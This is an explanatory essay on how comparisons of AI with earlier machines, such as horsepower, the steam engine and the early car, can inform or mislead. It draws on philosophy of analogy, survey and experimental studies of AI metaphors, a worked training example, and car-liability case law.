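# Historical technology analogies for machine learning and where they mislead

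## What it means to argue from an earlier machine

Machine learning is the part of artificial intelligence in which a program gets its behaviour mainly from data rather than from rules a programmer writes. Spam filters, film recommendations and chatbots all depend on it. Hardly anyone who uses these systems has built one, so people explain them by comparing them to machines they already know. They call AI a new kind of engine, compare it with the early automobile, or describe a chatbot as a clockwork figure and the training of a model as mining. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* catalogues comparisons used in policy debate. Separate evidence addresses how far such comparisons change what people expect of AI.

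The blog post *This engine has no horses* (lmorchard, 2025) explains large language models (the programs that chatbots run on) by saying, roughly, that AI isn't thinking, just as a car's horsepower isn't horses, though it can still get you places. This works very well as a quick warning about the word "thinking", but it also contains an argument that is easy to miss. The argument is that engineers borrowed a word from horses for an engine that has none, that "thinking" is a borrowed word too, and that there is therefore no thinking inside the AI. A reader who agrees has accepted a conclusion about AI based on a fact about cars.

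### The form of the argument

Philosophers call this an analogical argument: an inference that because two things are alike in known respects, they are alike in a further one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets out the usual form, which in plain words is:

1. S is like T in some respects that we know about.
2. S also has a feature Q.
3. So T has Q, or something close to Q.

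S is the source, the familiar thing the argument starts from (the car). T is the target, the less familiar thing the conclusion is about (the AI system). The argument doesn't guarantee its conclusion, and people who argue this way often claim very little for it. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid noted that the other planets orbit the sun as the Earth does, that they turn on their axes and that several have moons. He concluded only that it was "not unreasonable" to think they might have inhabitants. Susan Stebbing found the argument suggestive because its conclusion was so weak, but John Stuart Mill seems to have rejected it because nobody knew enough about the planets to say what else might matter.

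Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science who wrote on analogy in the 1960s, gave the subject much of its present vocabulary, though some of it goes back to John Maynard Keynes in 1921. She sorted the features of source and target into three groups, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* illustrates with the old comparison of gas molecules to billiard balls. The positive analogy consists of the features the two are known to share, such as mass. The negative analogy consists of the features in which they are known to differ, such as colour, which molecules lack. The neutral analogy covers whatever is not yet settled, such as whether molecules present the same cross-section as balls when they scatter off one another.

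The neutral part makes an analogy useful because it can suggest something new, but it can also mislead without anyone noticing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Niels Bohr's model of the atom. The model did well on hydrogen, which has one electron, but that success was a poor guide to atoms with more than one. When physicists applied the model to them, the neutral analogies turned out negative.

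Counting likenesses is a poor way to judge an analogy, because a likeness can be genuine and still have no bearing on the conclusion. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as", said of swans, behaves logically like "is congruent with", said of line segments. Each thing stands in the relation to itself, the relation runs both ways, and if it holds between A and B and between B and C, it also holds between A and C. Swans of one colour tend to gather in groups, but this likeness gives no reason to conclude that congruent line segments do.

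### Relations and surface features

In *Structure-Mapping*, the psychologist Dedre Gentner (1983) proposed a way to tell which likenesses matter in an analogy. Her rule is that an analogy carries over relations between things and drops the attributes that things have on their own. For example, saying that a battery is like a reservoir means that each stores energy and releases it to drive something else. Batteries and reservoirs may both tend to be cylindrical, but the comparison works equally well whether or not their shapes match.

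Her main example is the comparison of the atom with the solar system. The sun is yellow and hot, and no one who understands the comparison expects a yellow nucleus. What carries over is that a lighter body revolves around a heavier one which attracts it. Not every relation makes the trip, either. The sun is more massive than a planet and also hotter than a planet, and people transfer "more massive" but leave "hotter" behind. Gentner's explanation is that mass belongs to a connected system. Change the masses, the distance or the attraction and the motion changes with them, and the equations have the same shape in both cases:

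- solar system: force = G × (mass of sun × mass of planet) / distance²
- atom: force = k × (charge of nucleus × charge of electron) / distance²

Temperature appears in neither. Gentner calls this preference for connected systems of relations *systematicity*. When two things share only their looks, as a sunflower and the sun do, she calls it a "mere appearance" match, which can be appealing but explains very little.

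Adults seem to judge analogies this way when they are given one. Gentner and Jeziorski (1993) cite experiments in which people rated analogies as sounder when the two sides shared systematic relations. But people are less likely to think of an analogy themselves when the two sides lack a surface resemblance. In *Analogy*, Gentner (2025) describes a study by Trench and Minervino in which participants had to argue a case by analogy, and the case closely paralleled the plot of a popular film they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. When the case also resembled the film on the surface, 70% of them used the film, compared with 30% when only the underlying plot matched. Experts in a subject do better at this. Other people who meet a new machine are likely to think of an older one that looks or sounds like it, though it may work differently.

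Shared structure isn't enough by itself, though. Biologists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, and one can argue from this that Mars could have simple life. Mars today is more like Antarctica than Mars was 3.5 billion years ago, when it was probably warmer. By systematicity alone, the lakes should therefore be stronger evidence for life on Mars now than for life there then. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this is backwards, because the extra similarity is the cold, which works against life.

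### A test for comparisons between machines

The Mars case leaves out why the source has the feature in question. Hesse had already required such a reason. In the source, the feature carried over must be causally tied to the likenesses already known, and the target must not lack anything essential to that tie. For example, physicists once modelled heat as a fluid, and the model was very fruitful. But the theory of fluid flow depends on the fluid being conserved, and heat is not conserved, so on Hesse's view the analogy failed once physicists discovered this.

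Her causal condition is probably too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including its crooked path and sulphurous smell, and asked whether lightning would also be attracted to pointed metal. He knew of no cause linking these properties to an attraction to points, but his guess was still a good one, and he rightly concluded that he should test it by experiment.

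The philosopher Paul Bartha keeps Hesse's idea and loosens it. There must be a clear connection *of some kind* in the source between the known likenesses and the further one, and no known difference that would break the same connection in the target. For a comparison between machines, this comes down to four steps:

1. State the known likenesses.
2. State the further claim.
3. Ask what in the source made that claim true.
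4. Check whether the target has it.

Most of the work is in step 3, and it is the step that people skip.

The four steps are a procedure, not a law of logic. The philosopher John Norton argues that no general rule separates good analogies from bad ones and that whether an analogy is good depends on particular facts about the two things compared. Bartha (2020), in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, agrees that there is no universal rule but replies that the fact that should support the inference is often the very thing the inference is meant to establish. Both positions are compatible with the four steps, which help a reader see where to look but don't determine what they will find. The conclusion of an analogy that fails the test may still be true, but the analogy is no longer a reason to believe it.

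In the horsepower comparison, anyone can lift the bonnet and see that a car has no horses in it. The history of the word does not establish this, and "horsepower" is now just a unit for the rate at which an engine does work. AI cannot be checked so easily, and people disagree about what would count as thinking if they found it. The comparison therefore supports the modest but useful point that a borrowed name is no evidence that the new thing contains what the name used to stand for, but it does not support the claim that AI isn't thinking.

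A different argument from the engine holds up somewhat better. Quanta Magazine (2021), taking up a suggestion by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, presents the steam engine as a case in which practice came before theory. People built and improved engines, the laws of thermodynamics emerged from that long experimentation, and AI may be following the same path. According to the University of Houston's *Mysterious Heat*, however, engines and the science of heat developed together for a century and a half. The engine's development ran from the mid-1600s to about 1850, while the science began to take its modern form just before 1700 and was firmly established only after 1850. Engines still drove the theory, and this may be because every heat engine, whatever its design, turns a flow of heat into work and is subject to the same limit in doing so, which meant there was a single law to find. Whether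 learned systems have anything comparable in common is unknown, so in Hesse's terms this belongs to the neutral analogy. The steam engine gives people a reason to look for general laws of learning but no grounds for assuming they will find them.

Not every comparison needs this treatment. Gentner and Clement describe a range that runs from "electricity is like flowing water" to "the moon, the massy pearl of night", and the second is unlikely to mislead anyone about the moon. A metaphor describes one thing in terms of another. It becomes an analogical argument when someone offers the likeness as a reason to believe something further. The business scholar Ethan Mollick, whom lmorchard quotes, warns readers of his book *Co-Intelligence* that he will write about AI as if it were a person, so he is openly using a figure of speech. A reader who went on to infer that a chatbot will remember a favour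 would be making an argument, and a bad one. The wording may be identical in both cases, so whether a comparison is an argument depends on how someone uses it.

### How people make a learned system

Step 4 requires some knowledge of the target, which here is a learned system. A learned system is a program whose behaviour comes mainly from numbers adjusted on data, called weights or parameters. Training repeatedly adjusts these numbers.

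Quanta Magazine's *What Is Machine Learning?* explains the procedure using the task of recognising cats in photographs. The model is a mathematical function that takes in a photograph as a list of numbers and returns numbers that stand for "cat" or "not cat". People choose the function's general form, which engineers call the architecture; the data, here a set of correctly labelled photographs; and the objective, a formula that measures how far the model's outputs are from the right ones. A training algorithm then repeatedly runs the model, measures that distance and slightly adjusts the weights to reduce it, without anyone specifying what a cat's ear looks like.

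A minimal example of training can be worked out by hand. The model is y = w·x, with a single weight w that starts at 0. The data is a single point, where x is 2 and y should be 4. The objective is the squared error, (w·x − 4)². Calculus gives the slope of this error with respect to w as 2·x·(w·x − 4). If the slope is negative, raising w lowers the error. The training algorithm therefore subtracts a fixed fraction of the slope from w. This fraction is called the step size, and here it is 0.1.

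At the start the model's output is 0, which is 4 too low. The slope is 2 × 2 × (0 − 4) = −16, so w goes up by 0.1 × 16 = 1.6. Then the same again:

| Round | w before | Output for x = 2 | Squared error | Slope | w after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 16 | −16 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 0.64 | −3.2 | 1.92 |
| 3 | 1.92 | 3.84 | 0.0256 | −0.64 | 1.984 |
| 4 | 1.984 | 3.968 | 0.001 | −0.128 | 1.9968 |

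Each round closes four-fifths of the remaining gap, so w approaches 2. With a step size of 0.25, w would instead jump back and forth between 0 and 4 forever.

A person typed in the form of the model, the data point, the error formula and the step size, and the arithmetic produced the 2. Given a new input, x = 3, the model returns very nearly 6. Engineers call useful outputs for new inputs generalisation, and whether 6 is useful depends on facts outside the program. The data point (2, 4) fits "double it", "add two" and "square it" equally well, but for an input of 3 the last two rules would give 5 and 9. The model doubles because somebody chose a form that can only multiply the input by a fixed number. Larger systems have subtler versions of the same problem. Quanta Magazine mentions a cat recogniser that fits its training photographs so closely that it fails on a cat turned upside down.

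A large language model is trained with the same loop, but it has billions or even trillions of weights instead of one. It predicts the next word, or fragment of a word, in a text. No one has to label the data, because the text already contains the answer. The model assigns a probability to every fragment that might come next, and the training program then adjusts the weights so that the fragment that did come next would have had a higher probability. The program repeats this over an enormous quantity of writing.

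Developers then usually train the model further with rewards, a method called reinforcement learning. The model produces a whole reply and gets a score for it, instead of being measured against a right answer like the "4" in the small example. Training then shifts the weights so that high-scoring replies become more likely. The score may come from people's ratings or from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code runs. People choose how to score replies, but they don't write the ones that score well and may never have thought of them.

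CounterPunch's *Why AI Doesn't Think, Cannot Reason, Isn't Intelligent* (2026), an opinion piece, asks the reader to imagine a man who points a car at a cliff, puts a stone on the accelerator and shifts into drive. It argues that the man, not the car, did the driving. Likewise, it says, people conceived, coded and launched AI, so its output is only their product. The writer says of his own multi-step programs, "The models did what I coded them to do."

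People made both the car and the learning machine and set both going. The car argument draws two claims from this likeness, but only the first carries over to a large learned system. The first claim is that the output would not exist without human action, which is true in both cases because a person started the chain of events. The second is that the output holds nothing beyond what the coder put there. In the car's case that was true because the man chose each step and could see where the steps led. A programmer who writes out three hundred instructions is in much the same position, and so is someone training the one-weight model, because anyone with a pencil can work out beforehand that w will end up at 2. With billions of weights nobody can do the sum in advance, and Quanta Magazine describes the results of training as models that "do things we have no idea how to program". The car argument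 therefore doesn't support the second claim for such a system, though whether the system reasons is still an open question that the comparison can't settle.

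## How far analogies change what people expect of AI

A bad analogy does little harm unless people believe it. Critics of AI metaphors often treat three claims as one: that the public understands AI through comparisons, that people's attitudes to AI differ with the comparisons they favour, and that the comparisons cause those attitudes. There is good survey evidence that people can supply a comparison when asked, and some evidence that their comparisons correlate with how much they trust AI. The evidence on causes comes from a handful of experiments whose results don't all agree.

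### What people compare AI to

For *From tools to thieves* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues surveyed 12,933 Americans on the platform Prolific between May 2023 and August 2024. They recruited about a thousand people a month, except for four months missed because of technical problems, and matched the samples to the US population on gender, ethnicity, education and age. Each participant completed the sentence "AI is like … because …" and was told that no answer was wrong. The researchers discarded 276 answers that looked too much like ChatGPT's, used software to group the rest by meaning, and merged the groups by hand until 20 remained.

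People most often compared AI to a tool or a brain (10% each), followed by a search engine (9%), an assistant or a robot (8% each), and a computer (7%). Only 57 people (0.5%) described it as a thief. So the public doesn't share one picture of AI that a better metaphor could replace.

Some answers mention historical machines, but the figures don't show how many, because engines are counted in the tool group along with calculators, hammers and Swiss army knives. One participant in this group compared AI to a car engine because "the more you put into it the more you get out of it". That is a point about effort and reward, whereas the blogger lmorchard had used the car to make a point about thinking, and a reader could accept either point and reject the other. Answers in the animal group differ just as much. One person was thinking of teaching a dog tricks with rewards, and another of a tame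 wolf that might turn dangerous. We can therefore tell fairly little about what someone expects of AI from what they compare it to, unless they also give their reason.

The survey also asked people directly for a metaphor. Someone who had never compared AI to anything would still have come up with one, so the answers may not show what people have in mind when they open a chatbot.

Cheng and colleagues then scored every answer for how human-like it made AI sound. For each one, a language model estimated which pronoun would best replace "AI" in the sentence:

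score = log [ (probability of "he" + probability of "she") / probability of "it" ]

For "AI is a teacher", "he" or "she" is more likely than "it", so the score is above zero and the answer counts as human-like. The researchers scored warmth and competence by how close an answer's meaning was to words people associate with each quality. Over the survey period, human-likeness rose by 34% and warmth by 41%, while competence fell by 8%. Participants became more likely to mention a teacher, a friend, an assistant or a robot and less likely to mention a computer or a search engine.

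These scores measure wording, which is only a rough guide to belief. One participant described a dog that is gentle and loving but might suddenly bite, and the method scored this as warm. The data also end in August 2024, so they can't show what people compare AI to now. Making Science Public (2025), a blog that collects AI metaphors, describes a shift in metaphors once the public took up generative AI. It argues that popular earlier metaphors, such as "digital assistant" and "Swiss army knife", suggested something people control and can put down. This is one reader's interpretation, and the blog doesn't measure how much control users felt they had.

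### Metaphors and trust

The same participants answered questions about how far they trusted AI and how willing they were to use it in future. Cheng and colleagues worked out how much of the difference between people they could predict from three kinds of information, adding one kind at a time:

| Information used | Trust | Willingness to use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Date, age, gender, ethnicity and how often the person used AI | 12% | 10% |
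| Plus which of the 20 metaphors the person gave | 15% | 12% |
| Plus human-likeness, warmth and competence scores | 21% | 18% |

The steps in the last column don't add up exactly because of rounding. The paper's abstract cites the 21% and 18% as evidence that metaphors and perceptions "strongly predict" attitudes, but more than half of each figure comes from the first row. Knowing which metaphor a person chose adds three percentage points for trust and two for willingness to use AI, which is a real but small link. "Thief" was associated with low trust, and "brain" and "god" with higher trust.

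Even a strong link between metaphors and trust wouldn't show which influences the other. An illustrator who believes that AI companies took her work may call AI a thief because she already distrusts it. Frequent use could also lead people both to trust AI and to call it an assistant. People gave reasons for their metaphors too, and someone who writes that AI is like a wise friend because it gives helpful advice has already stated an attitude that will likely show up again a few questions later. Everyone answered the metaphor question first, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have influenced the answers on trust.

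Across all participants, more human-like metaphors were associated with slightly more trust in AI. But women and non-binary people gave more human-like metaphors than men did and trusted AI less, so human-likeness alone is not enough to infer trust. Their metaphors also portrayed AI as less warm and less competent, which may explain their lower trust.

Cheng and colleagues say their data don't allow conclusions about cause, since they surveyed different people each month. *Metaphors for AI*, another post on the Making Science Public blog, nevertheless treats the findings as evidence that trust "can be metaphorically manipulated". To show that, someone would have to change the metaphor and see whether trust changed.

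### Experiments that change the metaphor

Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, varied the metaphor used to describe a travel-booking chatbot in experiments with 260 participants. The "chatbot" was really one of five customer-support workers, who didn't know which metaphor each participant had seen. In the main experiment, participants read that the bot was "modeled after" a toddler, an inexperienced teenager, a shrewd travel executive or a trained professional travel assistant, or they read no metaphor. They then used it to plan a trip from Montreal to New York, Berlin or Paris. Other people had already rated the toddler and the teenager as less competent than the executive and the travel assistant.

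Average ratings, on scales from 1 to 5, came out as follows:

| Rating | Toddler or teenager | Executive or travel assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Expected ease of use, before the chat | 2.41 | 3.10 |
| Ease of use, after the chat | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Intention to go on using it | 4.25 | 3.42 |
| Willingness to cooperate with it | 4.39 | 3.69 |

People expected more of the system when the metaphor suggested competence, but after chatting with it, they rated it higher when the metaphor had been modest. The researchers attribute this reversal to contrast. People judge a system against what they expected, so a "toddler" that books flights impresses them and an "expert" that lacks an answer disappoints them. Participants who read no metaphor expected about as much (2.99) as those who read about an expert, so the modest metaphors seem to have worked by lowering expectations that were already high.

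People who had read about a warm character were more willing to cooperate with the bot and had longer conversations with it, averaging 101 words against 82. But warmth did not significantly affect whether they wanted to keep using it.

A follow-up compared five metaphors of increasing competence: a toddler, a middle schooler, a young student, a recent graduate and a trained professional. Only the toddler clearly stood out, with intention to keep using the bot at 4.42, against 3.35 for the professional. With only about 20 people per metaphor, the experiment could easily have missed smaller differences. In another study, 80 new participants read a description without trying the bot and were far more interested in the competent characters (2.95 against 1.5). A modest metaphor can therefore put people off a product but make them like it more once they have used it.

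This is good evidence that a metaphor can affect how people judge a particular product, at least for 15 minutes. But the metaphors were all human roles, not machines. Participants may also have taken "modeled after a toddler" as a fact about how the bot was built, and therefore about its limits. The experiment didn't test whether the metaphor changed what they believed about AI in general.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied this in a much larger experiment, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*. They recruited 900 people in the United States between January and May 2026 and kept the 815 who passed a reading test. Most participants read seven or eight pages of ordinary explanatory articles about either large language models or recommendation systems, the programs that suggest what to buy or watch. Some read a version with human-like wording, and others read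 the same content with that wording edited out. For example, the editing changed a statement that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do" to one that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

Before and after reading, participants answered questions about who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether people might lose control of it, whether it would replace workers, whether safety testing works and whether AI is good for society. The researchers analysed 13 outcomes with Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit two hypotheses, that the wording had an effect and that it had none. Unlike an ordinary significance test, a Bayes factor can therefore provide evidence that the wording had no effect.

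With the two technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes, including those on responsibility for harm. It was inconclusive on the other outcome, whether AI would match human teachers. For language models alone, there was weak evidence of an effect on the teacher question, but one weak result among 13 could easily be chance.

People's views of AI could change. Another 97 people read articles warning of catastrophic risks from AI, and afterwards they were much more pessimistic about its effect on society. They also had less confidence in safety testing, but that shift is harder to interpret because the questions about testing differed before and after. These 97 readers also had no comparison group, unlike those in the test of human-like wording. Still, the shift in views about society was large, and it was measured with the same question both times.

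Hou and colleagues conclude that a text's claims may matter more than its style, and they cite an earlier experiment by Nanna Inie and colleagues in which human-like wording didn't affect trust. They don't rule out effects that are too small for their sample to detect or that build up over months of exposure.

The travel-booking and reading results are compatible. A comparison may change expectations when people take new information from it. Learning that a bot resembles a toddler gives people a reason to expect less of it, while reading that a model "thinks" gives them little reason to change their minds if the article's facts are the same either way. This is only a hypothesis, because the experiments also differ in what they measured and in whether people used a system at all.

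People who write about AI metaphors often cite a 2011 experiment on crime by Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky. Participants who read about crime as a "beast" leaned towards law-and-order policies, while those who read about it as a "virus" gave more weight to measures like those used in public health. Cheng and colleagues write that people endorsed rehabilitation over punishment when crime was a virus. But as LawAI's *AI is Like…* points out, a majority favoured law-and-order responses under both metaphors, and the virus metaphor only made that majority smaller. Other researchers have since failed to reproduce the effect. Even if the effect were secure, the study would be a weak basis for claims about AI, because people already have firm views on crime and may have few on how a language model works.

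No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to test a historical machine as the metaphor. Such a study would give two groups the same facts, tell one that AI is like an early car and the other that it is like a clockwork figure, and ask both what AI can do and how far people can understand it. *AI is (not) the new* (2026) offers a framework for examining comparisons with earlier technologies, rather than an experiment. Older machines appear in the articles that Hou and colleagues used, but always mixed with other material. The human-like text on recommendation systems called them "smart engines", and the edited text called them "complex sets of algorithms". One of the warnings about catastrophic risk said that AI may soon "rival the immense power of nuclear weapons". Those warnings changed people's views, but nobody can tell how much of the change came from the weapons comparison and how much from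 the arguments around it.

### How comparisons reach the law

An analogy can also have consequences without changing public opinion, if lawmakers or judges use it. Matthijs Maas's survey for LawAI lists 55 analogies for AI, sorted by whether they describe what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what people use it for, or what side effects it has. Maas argues that analogies can affect policy at five stages: when people decide what to build, when researchers choose which effects to study, when a problem gets onto the regulatory agenda, when policymakers frame it, and when legislators and courts apply the law.

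The argument that analogies have an effect is strongest for the courts. Judges, especially in common-law countries, handle new situations by comparing them to old ones, and different comparisons lead to different rules. In the United States, Section 230 of a 1996 law protects online services from liability for what their users post. If a court treats a chatbot as a kind of search engine, its maker may get some of that protection. If the court decides that the chatbot produces content of its own, the maker may be liable for false or unlawful output. In 2023, the Supreme Court declined to decide how the law applies to recommendation algorithms. Parties to copyright suits also dispute whether an image generator is a collage tool. Lawyers have compared autonomous weapons to ordinary weapons, combatants, child soldiers and animals used in war, and each comparison has different consequences for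 whether using the weapons is legal.

In such disputes the comparison can help decide who pays or what is lawful, whatever the public thinks. Maas also describes analogies having influence at earlier stages, but that influence is harder to separate from other causes. For over a decade the US military spoke of "cyberspace" as another domain of conflict, like land or sea, and Maas says this helped support the creation of US Cyber Command. That may be true, but a military that wanted a bigger role online also had a reason to choose that word. In the Soviet Union of the early 1950s, Marxist-Leninist philosophers rejected the comparison between people and machines. Soviet science came to treat computers as tools to think with, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences didn't recognise the label "AI" until 1987. But the philosophers' rejection was part of a wider anti-American campaign against cybernetics,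 so politics may have shaped these outcomes more than the choice of metaphor did.

Maas also gives an example of people comparing an older machine to a newer one. In the early 2000s some people described electric vehicles as a "computer on wheels", and researchers have argued that this helped keep engineers interested in them after General Motors cancelled its EV1. Like the Cyber Command story, this claim is plausible but comes without a comparison case in which people described the technology differently.

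Maas doesn't try to rank the 55 analogies. He thinks an analogy can't really be wrong, only more or less suitable for some purpose. This view is reasonable when a court has to choose a category, since the choice depends partly on the law's purpose. It is less reasonable for the horsepower comparison, which people use to support a factual claim about whether AI thinks.

He also lists the internal combustion engine, along with electricity and fire, as a technology that spreads into many industries. Policymakers who make this comparison are likely to think about jobs, inequality and who owns the machines. They could be right about all of that without learning how the engine works or whether anything inside an AI system resembles thought.

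## The early automobile

Comparisons with the early car concern a product, the people who bought it and the people it hit, whereas comparisons with the combustion engine concern a part that many industries used. People use the early car to make at least three separate arguments about AI, each of which depends on a different part of the car's history. Designers argue that the first products made with a new technology copy what they replace. Some policy writers argue that cars were dangerous, that safety rules followed, and that AI will go the same way. Others expect AI to take decades to change how people live and work, because earlier technologies did.

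### The carriage without a horse

Early car designers borrowed heavily from horse-drawn carriages. Pete Koomen, a partner at the start-up investor Y Combinator, thinks AI developers are making a similar mistake. His example in *AI Horseless Carriages* (2025) is a Gmail feature that drafts emails with Google's model Gemini. He asked it to tell his boss that he wouldn't be in because his daughter had the flu. The draft was reasonable but wordy and formal, and his request was longer than the email he would have written.

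Koomen blames the app, not the model. A chatbot usually receives a system prompt, which gives standing instructions such as what tone to use, and a user prompt, which contains the particular request. Google writes Gmail's system prompt and keeps it secret. When Koomen wrote his own, describing himself as a busy 43-year-old who prefers one-line emails, the same request produced "Garry, my daughter has the flu. I can't come in today."

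Koomen traces Google's choice to an older division of labour. Programming is hard, so developers decided how software behaved in general, and users supplied only the details of each case. But anyone can write a system prompt in plain English, so he thinks users should write their own and developers should build the tools. He also thinks drafting is the wrong job for the model. A short email takes about as long to request as to write, whereas an assistant that read his incoming mail, sorted it and prepared replies would save him time.

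Koomen says the trouble with the first motor carriages was that builders replaced the horse with an engine without redesigning the vehicle for higher speeds. Gmail fits that pattern if Google put a capable model into an interface made for people who write every email themselves. Koomen supports this better with a demonstration than with the carriage analogy. Readers can send the same request to the same model under two different system prompts and compare the results. But the model is OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, and one of the prompts is Koomen's guess at Google's. The demonstration shows that a system prompt can make a large difference, but not how much of the stiffness of Gmail's drafts comes from Google's actual prompt.

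Koomen's history is weaker. He claims that the first tools built with a new technology "inevitably fail" because they mimic old ones, and he illustrates this with Richard Trevithick's steam carriage of 1803. He writes that nobody at the time could see what was wrong with it, but he also imagines a passenger of the period finding the ride unbearable and preferring a horse, and that passenger would have seen the problem. The carriage also ran on a boiler and a fire, so better seats wouldn't have made it a car. And copying doesn't always lead to failure. ChatGPT looks much like a messaging app, and hundreds of millions of people have worked out how to use it.

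Torres (2025), in *Why I'm Not Building Horseless Carriages*, accepts the comparison but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. At Drift, an earlier company of his, 200 customer managers dealt with thousands of customers and mostly followed templates. He infers that people want good results more than control, so he is building AI to handle 90% of a firm's customer messages without human involvement. Torres sells such systems and has an interest in the answer, but his objection shows that the analogy gives designers a reason not to copy the old product without establishing whether the new one should have more controls or fewer.

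In *Artificial Intelligence is a Horseless Carriage*, the blogger Terence Eden compares the name of the field to "horseless carriage". He thinks "artificial intelligence" gives the public a vague idea of where the technology is heading but obscures the interesting details. "Horseless carriage" was at least accurate, since it described a carriage without a horse. But as with "horsepower", the history of a name can't settle what AI is.

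### Rules written for another machine

In Britain, rules for self-propelled road vehicles came before the car. Parliament began to regulate these vehicles in 1861, when they were heavy steam traction engines, and Karl Benz didn't patent his motor car until 1886. This order doesn't fit the argument about regulation, which depends on danger having come before rules.

The best-known rules date from 1865. According to the reference article *Locomotive Acts*, Parliament limited road locomotives to 2 mph in towns and 4 mph in the country and required a crew of three, one of whom had to walk 60 yards ahead with a red flag. The Independent reports that carriage operators and the railway industry had lobbied hard for the law, so danger wasn't the only motive.

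The red flag is a poor example of the danger of regulating a technology too early, though people now cite it as one. Parliament dropped the flag in 1878 and instead required a crew member to walk at least 20 yards ahead, so the first British motorists needed someone on foot but no flag. (The Independent dates the end of the flag to 1896, which seems to confuse two changes.) The speed limits were a more serious obstacle. Light motor vehicles had developed in France and Germany, and people who wanted a British motor industry pressed for change.

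They got it with the *Locomotives on Highways Act 1896*, which put vehicles under three tons into a new class of "light locomotives" with a limit of 14 mph. Parliament left the old limits in force for heavy machines. Commercial Motor's *The Law of Locomotives*, a 1916 trade magazine guide, still lists 2 and 4 mph for them. The 1865 rules may have made sense for traction engines, which legislators had in mind, but they became absurd when a broad definition also covered cars. A law that defined AI by the systems of a single year could go wrong in the same way.

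Controls on drivers came next. Britain introduced vehicle registration and driving licences in 1904, though applicants didn't have to pass a test. An act of 1934, a year of record road casualties, made the test compulsory. Standards for the cars themselves took longer in the United States, where Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act in 1966, about 70 years after Americans first bought cars. It gave the federal government power to set safety standards for new vehicles. US government figures, rounded here, give an idea of the danger before and after:

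| Year | Deaths per 100 million vehicle miles | Deaths per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 1921 | 24 | 12 |
| 1966 | 5.5 | 26 |
| 2019 | 1.1 | 11 |

By 1966 each mile of driving was much safer than in 1921, but Americans drove so much more that their yearly risk of dying on the road had roughly doubled. Deaths per mile then fell by another four-fifths. The rate fell by about 3% a year both before and after 1966, so the trend alone can't show whether the 1966 act saved lives. It may have saved many, since the easiest improvements probably came first and progress might otherwise have slowed.

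These figures exist because a road death has a place and a date, and officials can estimate how far people drive. AI has no agreed equivalent of the vehicle mile. Without one, it is unclear who could measure the rising casualty rate that AI safety rules would follow if they developed as car safety rules did.

### Wild animals and stagecoaches

Judges couldn't wait for legislators. They had to decide cases about cars using precedents from before cars existed, so they too argued by analogy.

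In September 1905, 19-year-old Percy Pybus drove someone else's car into a street in Atlanta where children were skating and killed a boy named Branch Lewis. The boy's mother sued the car's owner and the two men who ran the garage where he kept it. Her lawyers argued that cars belonged in the same class as ferocious animals and that the law on owners of such animals should apply.

Powell (1907), in *Lewis v. Amorous*, rejected this comparison for the Georgia Court of Appeals. He wrote that the ferocity to fear was that of the drivers, and said of cars, "Until human agency intervenes, they are usually harmless." He joked that some judges had ridden in cars often enough to know that at times nothing will make them move. The lawyers had also cited cases about railway turntables, which attract children who get hurt playing on them. Powell answered that Pybus was not a child and was responsible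 for his own acts. Another court had already convicted Pybus of involuntary manslaughter.

Powell had asked why the rule about animals exists, a step people usually skip. The owner of a vicious bull has to guard against it because it can attack without anyone's help, which a parked car can't do. Powell still called cars dangerous when running and noted that Georgia, unlike many states, had not yet regulated them. Not all later courts accepted the decision, so it is better evidence of how a judge reasoned in 1907 than of the law today. Its reasoning also depends on a person coming between the machine and the harm, so a system that acts without a driver would need a new analysis.

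Donald MacPherson was driving carefully in New York when a wheel on his Buick collapsed, and he was thrown out and injured. The wheel's spokes were made of defective wood. Buick had bought the wheel from another company and hadn't inspected it. But under a rule called privity, a careless manufacturer was generally liable only to its own customer, and Buick's customer was the dealer who sold MacPherson the car. The law review article *One Step Forward Two Steps Back* (2026) traces this rule in New York from the arrival of *Winterbottom v. Wright*, an 1842 English case in which the driver of a broken-down mail coach could not recover damages.

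Cardozo (1916), in *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co*, held that Buick owed MacPherson a duty. New York judges had already held manufacturers and others liable to strangers in cases about a mislabelled poison, a painter's scaffold and an exploding coffee urn. Cardozo drew from these cases the principle that a maker must take care if a thing is reasonably certain to endanger life when carelessly made, and the maker knows that people other than the buyer will use it without testing it again. Buick had designed the car to go 50 miles an hour and given it three seats, and the dealer who bought it was the one person almost certain not to use it. Cardozo wrote that precedents from the days of the stagecoach "do not fit the conditions of travel to-day".

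Chief Judge Willard Bartlett's dissent had some merit. MacPherson's car had been going 8 mph, and at that speed a bad wheel was no more dangerous than it would be on a horse-drawn carriage, whose maker would have owed a stranger nothing. Bartlett thought any change in the law should come from the legislature. The carriage analogy fit this accident but not the higher speeds the car could reach. Cardozo's choice to consider those speeds seems better, because a manufacturer deciding whether to test a wheel has to think about all the journeys people will make on it.

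The decision was also narrower than its reputation suggests. In *The Myths of MacPherson*, Goldberg and Zipursky argue that Cardozo neither recognised a duty of care to the whole world nor adopted an early form of strict liability, under which a manufacturer is liable for harm from a defect even if it was careful. MacPherson still had to show negligence, and Cardozo left open whether the wheel's manufacturer could be liable.

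### From wheels to software

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) goes further on both points. An injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not negligence. The makers of defective components can also be liable. The directive counts software as a product, including AI systems, but exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

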